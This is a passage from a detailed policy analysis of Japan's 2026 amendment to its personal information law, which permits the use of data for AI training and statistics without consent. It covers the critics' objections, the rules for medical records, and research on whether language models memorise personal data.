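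The Japan Federation of Bar Associations, to which all practising lawyers belong, issued an opinion on 16 April, nine days after the bill reached the Diet. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom issued a protest on 10 July, the day the bill became law. By then critics could influence only the rules and guidelines.

### Notice and the right to refuse

The third demand would have required a supermarket to tell each customer about a forecasting project and leave out anyone who refused, whereas the exception only requires it to publish a notice. Koriyama's office describes this as a shift from consenting individually to finding and understanding what a company has published. Even a customer who finds the right notice has to work out from the project description whether their own records are included, and has no general right to refuse.

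The office also compares the exception with the opt-out route. The exception lets companies share sensitive information, which the opt-out route does not, yet it does not require them to file anything with the commission or let people object. The government can reply that buyers of opt-out data may use it to contact people, while recipients under the exception may not. But each company decides for itself whether its project qualifies, so in the office's view the system relies on companies' good faith.

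Some supporters of the basic idea wanted similar additions. In the opinions the commission collected in 2025, one respondent welcomed the proposal but wanted companies to assess privacy risks beforehand, notify people, let them opt out, keep records of sharing and answer requests for disclosure. Another regarded control over one's own information as the core of what the APPI protects, but still proposed a general clause allowing use without consent wherever the need for the data outweighed the person's loss of control. The dispute is therefore partly about the terms of an exception, since people who believe in a right to control data can accept some kind of exception.

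The commission responds that it sees little reason to involve each person in a use that has no direct effect on anyone. The secretariat's October draft lists searchable public notices and companies' duty to handle complaints among the safeguards.

This answer is more convincing for scraped public posts than for customer records. A developer that scrapes posts usually has no way to contact the people mentioned in them, and would have to collect more personal data to do so. But a supermarket chain could notify customers through its loyalty app at little cost. The Diet could have required individual notice only where the supplier already had contact details.

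A right to refuse would also be easier to provide in some cases. A chain can delete a customer's rows from a table before handing it over, but a developer can hardly remove them from a finished model. If one person's refusal would barely change a model, as AI specialists told the commission, letting that person opt out would do little harm. The harm would become serious if many people refused, or if those who refused differed from the rest. For example, patients with a stigmatised illness might be the most likely to refuse, and a medical model would then have the least data about them. But the government could probably have let people opt out of sharing their loyalty-card records without spoiling the results.

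### Names and addresses

The Centrist Reform Alliance wanted suppliers to remove names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. The minister replied that this is easy when the data is in a table but too burdensome when records are unstructured, and relied on the necessity condition instead. According to Watanabe, the government also plans to use the commission's rules to make recipients delete unneeded items as they go.

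Both sides therefore wanted unnecessary names removed, but they disagreed about which companies should have to remove them. The Constitutional Democrats' second demand would require every company that shared data without consent to remove names. The necessity condition lets a supplier leave them in unless they are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete, and the supplier is the first to judge whether they are. Outsiders will struggle to check that judgement because a public notice describes the project but does not show the records.

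As a compromise based on the minister's own distinction, the Diet could have required suppliers to delete names from tables and left free text to the necessity condition. Developers may need to match the same person across several sets of records, but companies can often make this possible without sharing names. For example, each supermarket chain could run its customers' telephone numbers through the same secret formula and send the developer the resulting codes instead of names or numbers. The same customer would then have the same code in all three sets. The method fails if the customer gave each chain a different number, and anyone who had both the formula and a list of telephone numbers could reverse it, but it would still be much safer than sending names.

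Removing names protects people less than the debate in the Diet might suggest, since other details can still identify one person. It mainly makes a developer's employees less likely to recognise a neighbour by chance and the records less useful to a thief. Those benefits are still worth having, particularly when deleting the names takes a few minutes.

### Leaks and misuse of raw records

Alliance members were also alarmed that "raw data", including unpublished medical histories with names attached, could go to so many kinds of organisation. Each transfer creates another copy, and a thief who breaks into the developer's system before it has cleaned or deleted the data will find ordinary personal records, whatever the developer plans to use them for.

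The commission received 4,602 breach notifications between January and March 2026, or about 50 a day, according to MLex's *Japan's privacy commission issues more supervisory guidance in 1Q*. That was 12% below the quarterly average for the previous fiscal year. Many of these reports concern small incidents, and the total doesn't show how often AI developers have breaches. But pooling data makes a single incident more serious, because a break-in at the developer could expose the customers of all three supermarket chains instead of just one.

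Several respondents had raised this with the commission in 2025. One expected companies to use so much data under the exception that a violation could do enormous harm. Another supported the proposal but wanted a duty to delete the records promptly once the statistical work was finished. The secretariat has since included deletion in its draft.

A third respondent was more concerned that the developer receiving the records could put them into a database that a chatbot searches before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), creating a searchable customer list. The respondent said this should clearly fall outside the exception. They thought written agreements and a ban on other uses would help, but also wanted technical controls on access, auditable logs, penalties for breaking the agreement, and ongoing monitoring.

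The government told the Diet that the risk of leaks and re-identification was extremely low because companies have to process the data until it is no longer information about individuals, which goes further than the APPI's rules on anonymised data. This reasoning does not cover the weeks or months in which the developer still holds the original records, though it may be sound for a result such as a table of sales figures. While the developer holds those records, people depend on its security duties and on whatever the commission adds to them.

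Privacy-enhancing technologies could reduce the risk. Federated learning creates no second copy of the data that could be stolen, and secure computation lets a developer analyse encrypted data without seeing its contents. The government said Japan was technically strong in this field, and that the commission would study how well the methods work and how to encourage businesses to adopt them. But a hospital or shop is still allowed to hand over readable records if it meets the conditions.

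The risk of leaks is a better argument for strict security than for consent. A hacker can steal a patient's records just as easily whether or not the patient agreed to the project. Consent offers more limited protection by letting cautious people stay out and discouraging companies from making copies they don't much need. Critics also objected that the new fines do not cover poor security, which gives companies less reason to protect the copies.

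### Public information that nobody agreed to share

Koriyama's office argues that people have not necessarily agreed to the reuse of facts about them, or to AI training on those facts, just because the facts are public. Its examples of sensitive facts include mental illness, abortion, dementia, disability, religion and criminal records. It fears that companies will gather scattered facts in one place, making it easier to identify people and discriminate against them.

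The government's defence relies on limits on what a company may do with the data, not on consent. The company may look for general patterns but may not compile a profile of a particular person. In 2025, one respondent wanted even fewer restrictions, and saw little reason to treat sensitive information differently from ordinary personal information when companies collect public material for statistics, provided they manage the data strictly.

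The critics' argument is strongest when the person had no part in publishing the information or has since changed their mind. If someone posts about a diagnosis and deletes the post a month later, a developer that collected it in the meantime still has a copy. Under the secretariat's draft, the developer would have to delete that copy only when it no longer needed it.

A stolen patient list posted online is a harder case, because anyone can read it. The APPI's ban on obtaining personal information dishonestly might stop a company that knew where the list came from, but a program that copies millions of pages would not identify the list as stolen. The commission could reduce this problem by telling developers to exclude sites known for leaked data.

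Filtering might protect people better than restoring the older rule about who published each fact. Developers could collect the pages but would have to remove sensitive information before training, much as the commission asked OpenAI to do in 2023. If the commission only recommends filtering, the privacy of people whose friends have written about them will still depend largely on each developer's own standards.

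### What the Diet left to the commission

The Diet voted on the exception before anyone knew exactly what it would cover. The Constitutional Democrats believe the Diet should have kept some control over the rules that will set the exception's scope.

This concern predated the bill. One respondent told the commission in 2025 that the merits of the reform could vary greatly depending on which AI development counted as making statistics. Another said they could not simply accept, without detailed examples, that the risk to people was small. Businesses had a similar complaint, though they worried more about strict rules than loose ones.

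The commission says it is leaving so much to its own rules because it wants the system to run smoothly. A sensible argument for this is that developers' methods change faster than the Diet amends the APPI, so a detailed definition written in 2026 might soon cover too much or too little.

Delegating the rules to the commission has so far given the critics some of what they wanted, because the safeguards in the secretariat's October draft are stricter than the wording of the act alone. But the draft is not final, and a future commission could relax the rules without a Diet vote.

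The Constitutional Democrats' first demand would have made that harder to do unnoticed. But if the commission had to bring its rules to the Diet first, the lower-house majority, which had already warned against a narrow interpretation, might have pressed it to loosen them. Critics who want strict rules may come to value the commission's independence, which protects it from such pressure.

### Profiling and discrimination

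After the final vote, Akahata wrote that people's medical histories, criminal records and beliefs could be diverted to other uses or exploited for discriminatory profiling. FACTA had predicted a dystopian future in which people are judged and discriminated against based on data.

The government replies that the exception does not cover scoring individuals. Critics can still warn that a company might score people secretly and that few outsiders would be able to notice. They can also warn that an insurer might apply a lawfully trained model to its own customers, for example to guess from their purchases who is likely to fall ill.

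Keeping sensitive records out of training would make such a tool harder to build, but companies could still use tools built in other ways. A rule on decisions about individuals would address the problem more directly. One respondent in 2025 made a related suggestion, that the law should forbid recipients of statistical data from taking measures or making decisions about people, instead of forbidding re-identification.

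### Scholars and civil groups

Scholars were not united against the exception. In *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消*, Hiromitsu Takagi (2025), a researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, recalled telling the commission in June 2024 that the existing law over-regulated data use and generative AI. He presented these slides to the government's study group on 21 January 2025, the day before the commission first suggested the exception. They show support for looser rules in general, but Takagi could still have objected to how the 2026 bill loosened them.

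Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative and information law, gave a fairly favourable view of the whole bill on 28 May 2026, two days after it passed the lower house. In the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), Uga described the bill as an attempt to balance regulation and relaxation. Uga most welcomed its first step towards effective enforcement, but wanted that step to go further.

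Akahata reported opposition to the exception among the expert witnesses at the upper-house hearing on 19 June, though the party that publishes the newspaper was campaigning against the bill. After the bill was enacted, the Meiji University scholar Harumichi Yuasa (2026) wrote *｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが* for the website of the business magazine Toyo Keizai. According to its headline, the amendment will help AI development, but using data without consent increases the risk of privacy violations and crime.

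The positions of civil groups are less clear. MyDataJapan, which promotes people's control over their own data, sent the commission an opinion in 2025, but the commission summarized the opinions without naming who gave them, so the summary does not show whether the group rejected the exception or would have accepted it with conditions. One respondent said companies must never use people's information without their knowledge.

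### Editorials and public opinion

It is hard to tell how many people outside these groups shared the objections. The clearest editorial against the bill appeared in Akahata, a party newspaper and so a poor guide to the press in general. No pollster appears to have asked the public about the exception. The commission held its 2024 consultation before it proposed the exception, so the responses don't show what the public thought of it.

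A poll during the debate might not have settled much. If FACTA was right that the public had hardly noticed the bill, most respondents would have first heard of the exception from the pollster. A question about hospitals sharing named patient records would probably have got a very different answer from one about statistics that identify nobody, although the exception allows companies to use those records to produce such statistics.

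## Whether training a model removes personal information

The exception depends on the assumption that a model trained on many people's records contains nothing about any one of them. Expert witnesses disputed this in both houses of the Diet, and research partly supports them. Models sometimes retain individual records, but the risk varies greatly with the size of the model, the amount of training data and how often the same text appears in that data.

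### The witnesses and the government's answer

Watanabe summarises the witnesses' point as "training a foundation model is not a process of anonymisation". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, that companies adapt to many tasks. The witnesses argued that turning personal information into a model does not automatically stop it being personal information. Someone might still recover details from the model, or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

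Watanabe describes these witnesses only as favouring stronger protection. Akahata names the four people who testified in the upper house on 19 June: Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital; Chisako Gono, secretary-general of a national federation of consumer groups; Noriya Ishikawa, a lawyer; and Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University professor who supported the bill. Kuroda and Gono criticised the bill, but neither Watanabe nor Akahata attributes the remark about foundation models to a named witness.

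The government answered, as it had on leaks, that the risk is extremely low because the result must no longer be information about individuals. It also promised rules requiring companies to prevent anyone from restoring the original data. It said that anyone who improperly reconstructed personal details from the results would already be breaking the APPI's ban on acquiring personal information dishonestly.

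The two sides disagreed partly because the witnesses described what training does, while the government described what the law requires of the result. If a model can reproduce a patient's history, its developer has produced information about an individual, and the training probably fell outside the definition of making statistics. The government therefore explained more about which models qualify than about how many will.

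Before it collects the data, a developer has to decide whether it can use the exception, but it can only measure what a model has retained after training it. The ban on reconstruction may deter companies in Japan, but it would be unnecessary if nobody could reconstruct anything.

### Why a model differs from a table of averages

If a hospital calculates the average length of stay of 10,000 patients, nobody can work out from that average how long any one patient stayed.

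Averages protect personal information less well when the group is small. If ten employees earn ¥5 million on average, and the average falls to ¥4.8 million when one leaves, that employee earned ¥6.8 million. Statisticians have long withheld figures for small groups for this reason.

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software predicts the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this across all the training text.

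A model can predict most words from general patterns. For example, many hospital notes that begin "the patient was discharged on the third" continue with "day". But no general pattern of language or medicine predicts that a lighthouse keeper in a certain village has a certain rare disease. To predict a sentence stating that fact well, the model has to retain something of the sentence itself. A model is therefore most likely to need to store unusual records in order to reproduce them, and these records are also the easiest to trace to a person.

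A single unusual sentence in a huge collection may have almost no effect on the model, because the training software adjusts the parameters for it only once.

### What someone could learn from a model

Researchers call it memorisation when a model can reproduce part of its training data. For example, someone might type the beginning of a patient's note and get the rest back. A model may also complete a routine sentence correctly without having seen that patient's note, so a correct completion is not always memorisation.

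Membership inference means judging whether a person's record was in the training data. It usually relies on a model predicting text it has seen slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. If a developer trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, learning that someone's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis. Learning that it was in a collection of supermarket purchases may reveal little.

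A model can also infer sensitive facts it has never seen. In *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 study, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments from real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer up to 95% of the time.

Removing the records of the people in that experiment from the training data would not have protected them, because the model applied general knowledge to what they had written. The upper-house committee mentioned both identification and inference in its resolution, but they need different remedies. Developers can reduce memorisation by changing how they train a model, while preventing harmful inference mostly depends on controlling how people use the model.

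### What recent studies found

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Anran Li and colleagues examined general models that developers had trained further on medical texts, standard medical tests or real clinical data, including more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They found that memorisation was common in all three settings, and significantly higher than other researchers had reported for general text.

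Some of the text the models repeated was useful, such as accurately recalled clinical guidelines, and some was standard wording found in many documents. But the models also reproduced sensitive clinical content. For privacy, the share of text a model can repeat matters less than whether that text contains information about a patient.

Jamie Hayes and colleagues found a lower risk in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They tested one of the strongest known methods of membership inference on models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, using a large collection of web text. The method takes a lot of computation because it compares a model with many others trained on different selections of the data.

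The method scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of its results for individual passages were so unstable that they were statistically no better than a coin toss. This is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to tell whether an ordinary web page was in the training data. It is weaker evidence about rare records, because a few people could be much more exposed than the average suggests. The experiment also used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

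Another 2025 study, *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, helps explain why the two results differ. John Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models and estimated that each parameter can store about 3.6 bits of information. The models memorised their training data until they ran out of capacity. When trained on more data than they could store, they relied more on general patterns and memorised less of each passage.

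By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes. That is a tiny fraction of the text on the web, but it might be enough to hold all of a small hospital's notes. The comparison is rough, because a model already trained on web text may have less spare capacity. Still, it suggests that developers who fine-tune a large model on a small set of records should worry most.

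### What raises the risk

Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that models generated a passage appearing ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. Removing duplicates is therefore one of the easiest ways to protect personal information.

Duplicate text is difficult to remove from training data because many copies are not exact. A news report of an arrest may appear on dozens of sites with small changes, so someone with a widely reported criminal record could be more exposed than someone whose illness a friend mentioned once. Hospital doctors often copy text from one visit's notes into the next, which can repeat the same patient's details many times.

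Larger models also memorise more, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) by comparing models of different sizes from the same families. They recovered more text when they gave a model a longer passage to start from. This matters for judging harm, because someone who must already know most of a patient's record to obtain the rest gains less than someone who needs only a name.

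These findings suggest that a developer could lower the risk considerably by removing duplicates, using the smallest model that can do the task, and training for fewer passes over a small dataset. These steps don't guarantee that a particular person's record is safe.

### Differential privacy

Of the defences discussed in the Diet, differential privacy comes closest to a guarantee about the finished model. It limits how much one person's record can change the result of a calculation.

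To define it, take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other does not. Let M be a calculation with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results S:

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

P means probability, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is zero, the person's record makes no difference to the result, and the larger ε gets, the more the result may reveal about them. Developers of AI models usually use a slightly weaker version that allows a very small probability of exceeding the limit.

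Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a rare disease. The true number is three if Sato is one of them and two if not. Anyone who knows about the other two patients could work out from the exact number whether Sato has the disease, so the clinic adds a random amount, which may be negative. The table shows the effect of adding Laplace noise, a standard kind, at two settings of ε.

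| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 1 patient | 10 patients |
| Chance of publishing 3 or more if Sato has the disease | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of publishing 3 or more if Sato does not | 18% | 45% |
| Most certain an observer can become, starting from even odds | 73% | 52% |

With the stronger setting, an observer learns almost nothing about Sato. But an average error of ten makes a count of three useless, though it would hardly matter in a count of 10,000. Differential privacy therefore works best for facts about large groups, and it can hide the rare patterns a medical researcher may be looking for.

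To train a model with differential privacy, a developer limits how much each training example can change the parameters and adds noise to every update. This takes more computing power and usually makes the model less accurate.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of no more than 2. When Google's researchers gave the model the beginnings of passages from its training data, they found no detectable memorisation. But it performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy some five years earlier.

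Google's guarantee also applies to each passage of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than to each person, so someone who appears in hundreds of passages gets much weaker protection than someone who appears in one. If the commission recommends differential privacy, it will need to specify what the guarantee should cover as well as the value of ε. For hospital records, the obvious choice would be everything about one patient.

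### The other defences

Watanabe lists several other methods that came up in the Diet. They protect data at different stages, and each has its own costs.

| Method | What it does | What it doesn't solve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Trains a model where the records already are | The finished model can still memorise | Participants need compatible systems and data |
| Secure computation | Analyses encrypted data | The finished model can still memorise | Much slower computing |
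| Synthetic data | Replaces real records with invented ones that have similar statistics | The invented records may copy unusual real ones | Rare patterns may disappear |
| Masking and filtering | Removes personal details from data, or blocks them in a model's answers | Filters miss some details | Checking, and loss of useful information |
| Unlearning | Tries to remove the influence of chosen records after training | It is hard to prove that nothing remains | Further training and testing |

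Federated learning and secure computation protect the original records, but they don't resolve the witnesses' objection by themselves. Three hospitals could train a model together without exchanging any patient notes, and the model might still repeat one. The hospitals would need to add differential privacy or another protection for the finished model.

Filters on answers are useful for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers. They do much less if the company publishes the model, since anyone who downloads it can remove them. The company also can't recall the copies if it later discovers that the model has memorised someone's medical history.

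If someone asks a developer to erase their data, the most reliable way to make a trained model unlearn it is to delete the record and train the model again from the beginning, which may cost too much for a large model. Cleaning the data before training, as the commission asked OpenAI to do in 2023, is usually cheaper.

### Which AI development fits the exception

The definition depends on what a developer produces, while the technical risk also depends on the data and the training method, so the two don't always match. The table compares the reading that Watanabe and three colleagues gave in May with what the research suggests about memorisation. The entry on sales forecasts applies the same tests to the supermarket example.

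| Kind of development | Fit with the definition | Risk that the model retains personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast from many shoppers' purchases | Good | Usually low with a simple model |
| First-stage training on web text | Probably good | Low for most passages, higher for widely copied ones |
| Fine-tuning to add general knowledge of a field | Possible | Potentially high with a small set of records |
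| Training on people's ratings of a model's answers | Possible if the ratings are anonymous and concern general quality | Depends on what the ratings contain |
| Adapting a model to one person's tastes or history | Poor | High, since the purpose is to reflect that person |
| Letting a chatbot search personal files | Needs another legal basis | The files remain readable whatever the model retains |

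Fine-tuning for a specialised field is the hardest case. A developer might train a language model on 13,000 patients' notes to answer general questions about treatment. The purpose is general, which favours the exception, but Li and colleagues found memorisation in this kind of project. A commission rule that approved all training for general medical knowledge would not distinguish this model from a simple one that predicts how many beds a hospital will need.

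The commission could require developers to test whether their models reproduce personal information. For example, a developer can add invented patient records to the data before training and check afterwards whether the model reproduces them. If it does, the developer has a clear reason not to release the model, though passing the test wouldn't prove that every real record was safe. The commission could require stricter tests for sensitive data, small datasets and models that the public can download.

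So far the commission has mostly described the result it wants, which is a model with no remaining link to particular individuals. The secretariat plans to give specific examples in guidelines. Those examples could matter more to developers of generative AI than the definition, which applies to a sales table in the same way as to a chatbot.

The lawyers also point out that existing law never settled whether a company that holds a trained model holds personal data. The exception generally forbids developers to pass on the data they received, so licensing a model might break that rule if personal details remain inside it. Watanabe and colleagues advise developers who plan to give a model to someone else to consider how much of the original data remains, whether anyone could restore it and what kind of model it is.

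## Medical records without patients' consent

The exception departs furthest from existing practice on medical records. Hospitals hold detailed, unpublished information that patients can't easily avoid giving them, and doctors who reveal it without good reason commit a crime. Japan already had a special law for sharing patient records with researchers, under much stricter conditions than the exception's. Critics asked why a company would use that law once the exception offered an easier way to get the same records.

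### The medical data act and the exception

The Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, or medical data act, took effect in May 2018. According to a government outline of the act, a hospital, clinic or municipality tells each patient that it plans to supply their records, and the patient can opt out. The records go to an operator that the government has certified after a strict review. The operator removes identifying details from the records and supplies them to researchers at universities, drug companies and device makers.

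At first, operators could supply only anonymised records, which meant deleting unusual values and the names of rare diseases. A 2023 revision also let them supply pseudonymised records that keep those details, according to a summary by the Cabinet Office (内閣府). Only government-certified users may receive pseudonymised records. These users may not try to identify patients and generally may not pass the records on.

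Koriyama's office compared this law with the exception on four points.

| | Medical data act | Statistics exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive data | Certified operators receive the original records; only certified users receive pseudonymised ones | Any business or public body that meets the conditions |
| Processing | The operator must anonymise or pseudonymise records before supplying them | No general duty to remove names |
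| Staff secrecy | A duty of secrecy with criminal penalties | Security duties, but no equivalent secrecy offence |
| Refusal | Individual notice, and a right to stop the supply | Public notice, and no general right to refuse |

Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance called this a "reversal". The Diet had passed the medical data act as a special exception to the APPI's consent rule and required safeguards in return. The general law would now let companies skip most of those safeguards. According to Watanabe, the government replied that the two laws have different aims, since the APPI covers every field and the amendment's exception allows only statistics. The government also still objected that certification would defeat the exception's purpose.

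The two laws differ in what they let researchers produce. Under the medical data act, a drug company can study individual patients' pseudonymised records and use them to support an application for a new medicine. A developer using the exception must produce a result that describes no specific person, but during its work it may hold more revealing records than a certified user would.

The aims also overlap in practice. The Japan Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, helps run one of the certified operators. The projects this operator has supplied include a company's AI service that was trained on anonymised records to predict people's health.

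The small scale of the certified route is a better argument for the government. Cabinet Office figures from March 2026 show 178 suppliers of records across the three operators, in a country with roughly 8,000 hospitals. The operators had supplied anonymised data 114 times since the government certified the first of them in December 2019. But certification may not be the main obstacle. In December 2025 the medical association asked the government to reduce the paperwork for patient opt-outs and to put more data into the existing system. The Diet could have done both and still required certification for medical records.

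### The figure of 6.18 million people

Arguing that the new fines were too weak, Koriyama's office also said that the medical information of 6.18 million people was already in circulation. The number is right, but describing the information as in circulation is misleading. The number is the sum of the Cabinet Office's figures for how many people's records each of the three certified operators had collected, which were about 3.38 million, 2.57 million and 230,000.

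The operators collected these records under the medical data act, after patients were notified, and may supply them to researchers only in processed form. None of the records came through the exception, which isn't in force. The total may count some people twice, because some hospitals supply more than one operator. A later count is about 6.8 million.

Operators can collect records on a large scale while letting patients refuse. The medical association's operator had obtained the electronic records of about 2.25 million people by August 2025, and about 0.1% of patients opted out. Some patients probably trusted the system, and others probably never read the notice. Either way, the operator lost very little data, which makes it harder to argue that a right to refuse would harm medical AI. More people might refuse if the recipient were a commercial developer they had never heard of.

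### Doctors' duty of secrecy

Article 134 of the Penal Code makes it a crime for doctors, pharmacists and some other professionals to reveal, without good reason, a secret they learned about someone through their work. The maximum penalty is six months' imprisonment or a fine of ¥100,000. Other laws impose similar duties on nurses and other health workers. These duties are separate from the APPI's consent rules, so waiving those rules does not remove them.

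Koriyama's office argued that the exception would weaken this duty through the "back door". Patients confide in doctors because doctors keep secrets, but under the exception, a hospital could publish a notice, sign an agreement and send their records to a company whose staff have no equivalent duty.

A member of the Centrist Reform Alliance asked the health ministry about this. According to Watanabe, a parliamentary vice-minister answered that sharing records under the exception does not automatically excuse a breach of secrecy. Whether the doctor had a good enough reason depends on all the circumstances, including whether sharing the records was appropriate. Meeting the exception's conditions counts in the doctor's favour but is only one factor.

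The exception therefore protects hospitals less than it protects supermarkets. Because the APPI's conditions apply to the hospital as an organisation while Article 134 applies to individuals, managers could decide to share records and leave their doctors exposed to prosecution.

Prosecutions seem unlikely because prosecutors can bring this charge only if the victim complains, and patients who receive no individual notice may never find out that the hospital shared their records. Still, a cautious hospital lawyer may not want to assure doctors that they are safe on that basis.

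### An example: pancreatic scans for a diagnostic model

A software company might ask a hospital for scans of 5,000 patients, with the doctors' follow-up notes, to train a model to recognise pancreatic cancer earlier. The minister, who gave a similar example in the Diet, wanted suppliers to delete names and anything else clearly unnecessary before sharing the data.

#### What the APPI permits

Training the model probably counts as making statistics, since the model learns how tumours generally look and change. Using the finished model to examine a new patient is a separate activity, and the ordinary rules apply to it.

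The company needs the scans, their dates and what later happened to each patient. It must be able to link a scan from March to a note from October about the same person, but a code number is enough for that. Scan files usually carry the patient's name, birth date and hospital number in fixed fields, which software can delete in bulk. Under the government's interpretation of the necessity condition, the hospital would break the law if it carelessly left the names in.

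Identifying details are harder to remove from doctors' notes, where a doctor may have typed a patient's name in the middle of a sentence or mentioned an employer or a sister's illness. How the secretariat's October draft applies to these notes depends largely on how much effort the commission expects before it accepts that deleting such details is technically difficult.

The hospital could avoid the problem by having its own staff extract the tumour's size, stage and treatment dates into a table, and sharing that instead of the notes. This would keep the notes in the hospital, but it would take many hours, and the company might miss useful details it hadn't thought to request.

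Once the hospital and the company have published their notices and signed an agreement, the APPI allows the hospital to hand over the files. The hospital does not have to tell the 5,000 patients or leave out those who would object.

#### What secrecy and research ethics still require

The doctors still have to justify the transfer under Article 134. If they delete the names and the company can't tell whose scan it has, they can argue that they have revealed nobody's secret. The argument is weaker for a patient with a very rare tumour, because an acquaintance at the company might recognise them from their age and treatment dates. No court has yet decided how much weight to give the exception's conditions.

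Three ministries also issue ethical guidelines for medical research on people. Where these apply, a hospital normally needs an ethics committee to review the research plan. If it uses existing records without asking for consent, it generally has to inform patients or publish the details, and let patients refuse. Patients might therefore still have a right to refuse under the guidelines, even though the amended APPI doesn't give them one.

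It is unclear whether this project would count as research under the guidelines, because the company is developing a product and the hospital may only supply records. If the hospital's doctors help design the study and publish the results, the guidelines are much more likely to apply. The ministries could also change the guidelines to match the exception, which would remove the patients' right to refuse, or they could state that the right remains.

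Hospitals can use guidelines on medical data for AI development that the health ministry issued in September 2024 (Ochiai, 2026, *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*). The guidelines explain how to create and use pseudonymised records at different stages of development, but the ministry wrote them before the commission proposed the exception.

#### Other ways to get the scans

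A hospital that wants to study pancreatic cancer itself may not need the exception, because it could rely on the academic exemption instead. Ochiai points out that the amendment expressly counts hospitals as academic research institutions, which settles a long-standing doubt about research done there. The academic exemption would not cover a company's product development.

The amendment also relaxes the public health exception. The exception currently applies only where consent is difficult to obtain, and the amendment adds cases where there is a reasonable ground for not asking for it. This might help a regional study of cancer screening, but a company would find it hard to present an ordinary commercial model as a public health measure.

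The company could also use the medical data act. If the government certified it as a user, it could receive pseudonymised records that still included the rare cases, and the patients would have had notice and a chance to refuse. The main drawbacks are that the company would have to go through certification and would depend on whichever hospitals already supply an operator.

### Doctors, researchers and patients

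The Japan Medical Association opposed the exception more than a year before the bill. In an opinion of 14 March 2025, it told the commission that it would be "extremely dangerous" to let businesses with little understanding of privacy or security receive sensitive information merely because they had published a notice. It pointed out that a doctor treating a patient must confirm the patient's identity and get their consent before seeing their past records on the national system, whereas under the proposal a company with no part in the treatment could receive the same information without consent.

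The association also asked who would check that the finished statistics no longer corresponded to particular people, and who would be responsible if they did. The amended law mostly leaves this to the companies, and the commission can investigate afterwards.

By September 2025 the association was arguing that the exception would be a "big brake" on the reuse of medical data, because patients would lose trust. It pointed to the national system for checking health insurance, where officials had linked some people to the wrong records. The association said the resulting distrust was the main reason people were slow to adopt the new digital insurance cards. This is a reasonable warning about what a scandal could do, but it doesn't show that patients would object to a well-run project.

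The association has an interest in the outcome because its vice-president chairs one of the three certified operators, which could lose business if companies can go directly to hospitals. Tomohiro Kuroda, who criticised the bill before the upper-house committee, heads another. Their experience also helps them judge which safeguards are practical.

Medical researchers also objected. The Japanese Medical Science Federation, an umbrella body for medical societies, and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics wrote jointly to the commission on 18 June 2026. In the letter, 日本医学会連合's *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第30条の2第5項）」を懸念する意見書* (2026), they argued that medical data science depends on trust that researchers had built over many years. They cited disputes over Australia's My Health Record in 2019 and Britain's National Health Service in 2021 as examples of what happens when governments hurry.

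The researchers wanted medical institutions to share only the data that a project needs, but did not ask the Diet to drop the exception. They thought this limit would lead naturally to pseudonymised records. They also wanted the law to impose security duties on recipients, and suggested certification or privacy-enhancing technologies as ways to do it.

Their letter wrongly suggested that the bill left recipients' security entirely to guidelines, since Article 30-2(14) applies the APPI's ordinary security duties to them. But nobody checks beforehand whether a recipient can carry out those duties. The federation complained that hospitals would therefore have to judge a software company's security before sending it records. A small clinic almost certainly has no staff who can do this, though a large university hospital may.

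After the bill passed, Min-Iren, a national federation of hospitals and clinics, called for a prompt revision of the law in a statement on 13 July. It said the Diet should at least require processing that stops anyone from identifying individuals. It noted that genetic information can also affect a patient's relatives, and feared that people who lost trust might avoid treatment or refuse to take part in research.

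Patients' organisations were involved mainly in the wider debate about health data. In March 2026, the national federation of cancer patients' groups and another patients' organisation, PPeCC, submitted papers to a government working group on using medical data without consent. The cancer federation's vice-chair, Naomi Sakurai, sits on the Cabinet Office study group that is designing new rules. Patients can reasonably want both privacy and research. For example, someone with a rare cancer may be unusually easy to identify and also have the most to gain if hospitals pool scans.

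### The planned health-data law

The study group began work in September 2025 and published an interim summary in January 2026. If the group concludes that the law must change, the government aims to submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session. At its meeting on 31 August 2026, the group considered the aim of using a common identifier for each patient to analyse different health databases together.

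Some participants want to move away from consent altogether. A summary of the group's first five meetings records a proposal to review each use of the data instead, with clear prohibitions, a secure place to analyse records and heavier penalties. Supporters thought this could protect patients better, reduce hospitals' work and make more data available.

Like the exception, this model would be based on doubts about consent, but it would have much stronger controls. It could also make the reversal worse. If a review body refused a company's request for cancer records, the company might ask individual hospitals for similar records under the exception. The Diet could prevent this by making the new law the only route to medical records, or by requiring the same review for both routes.

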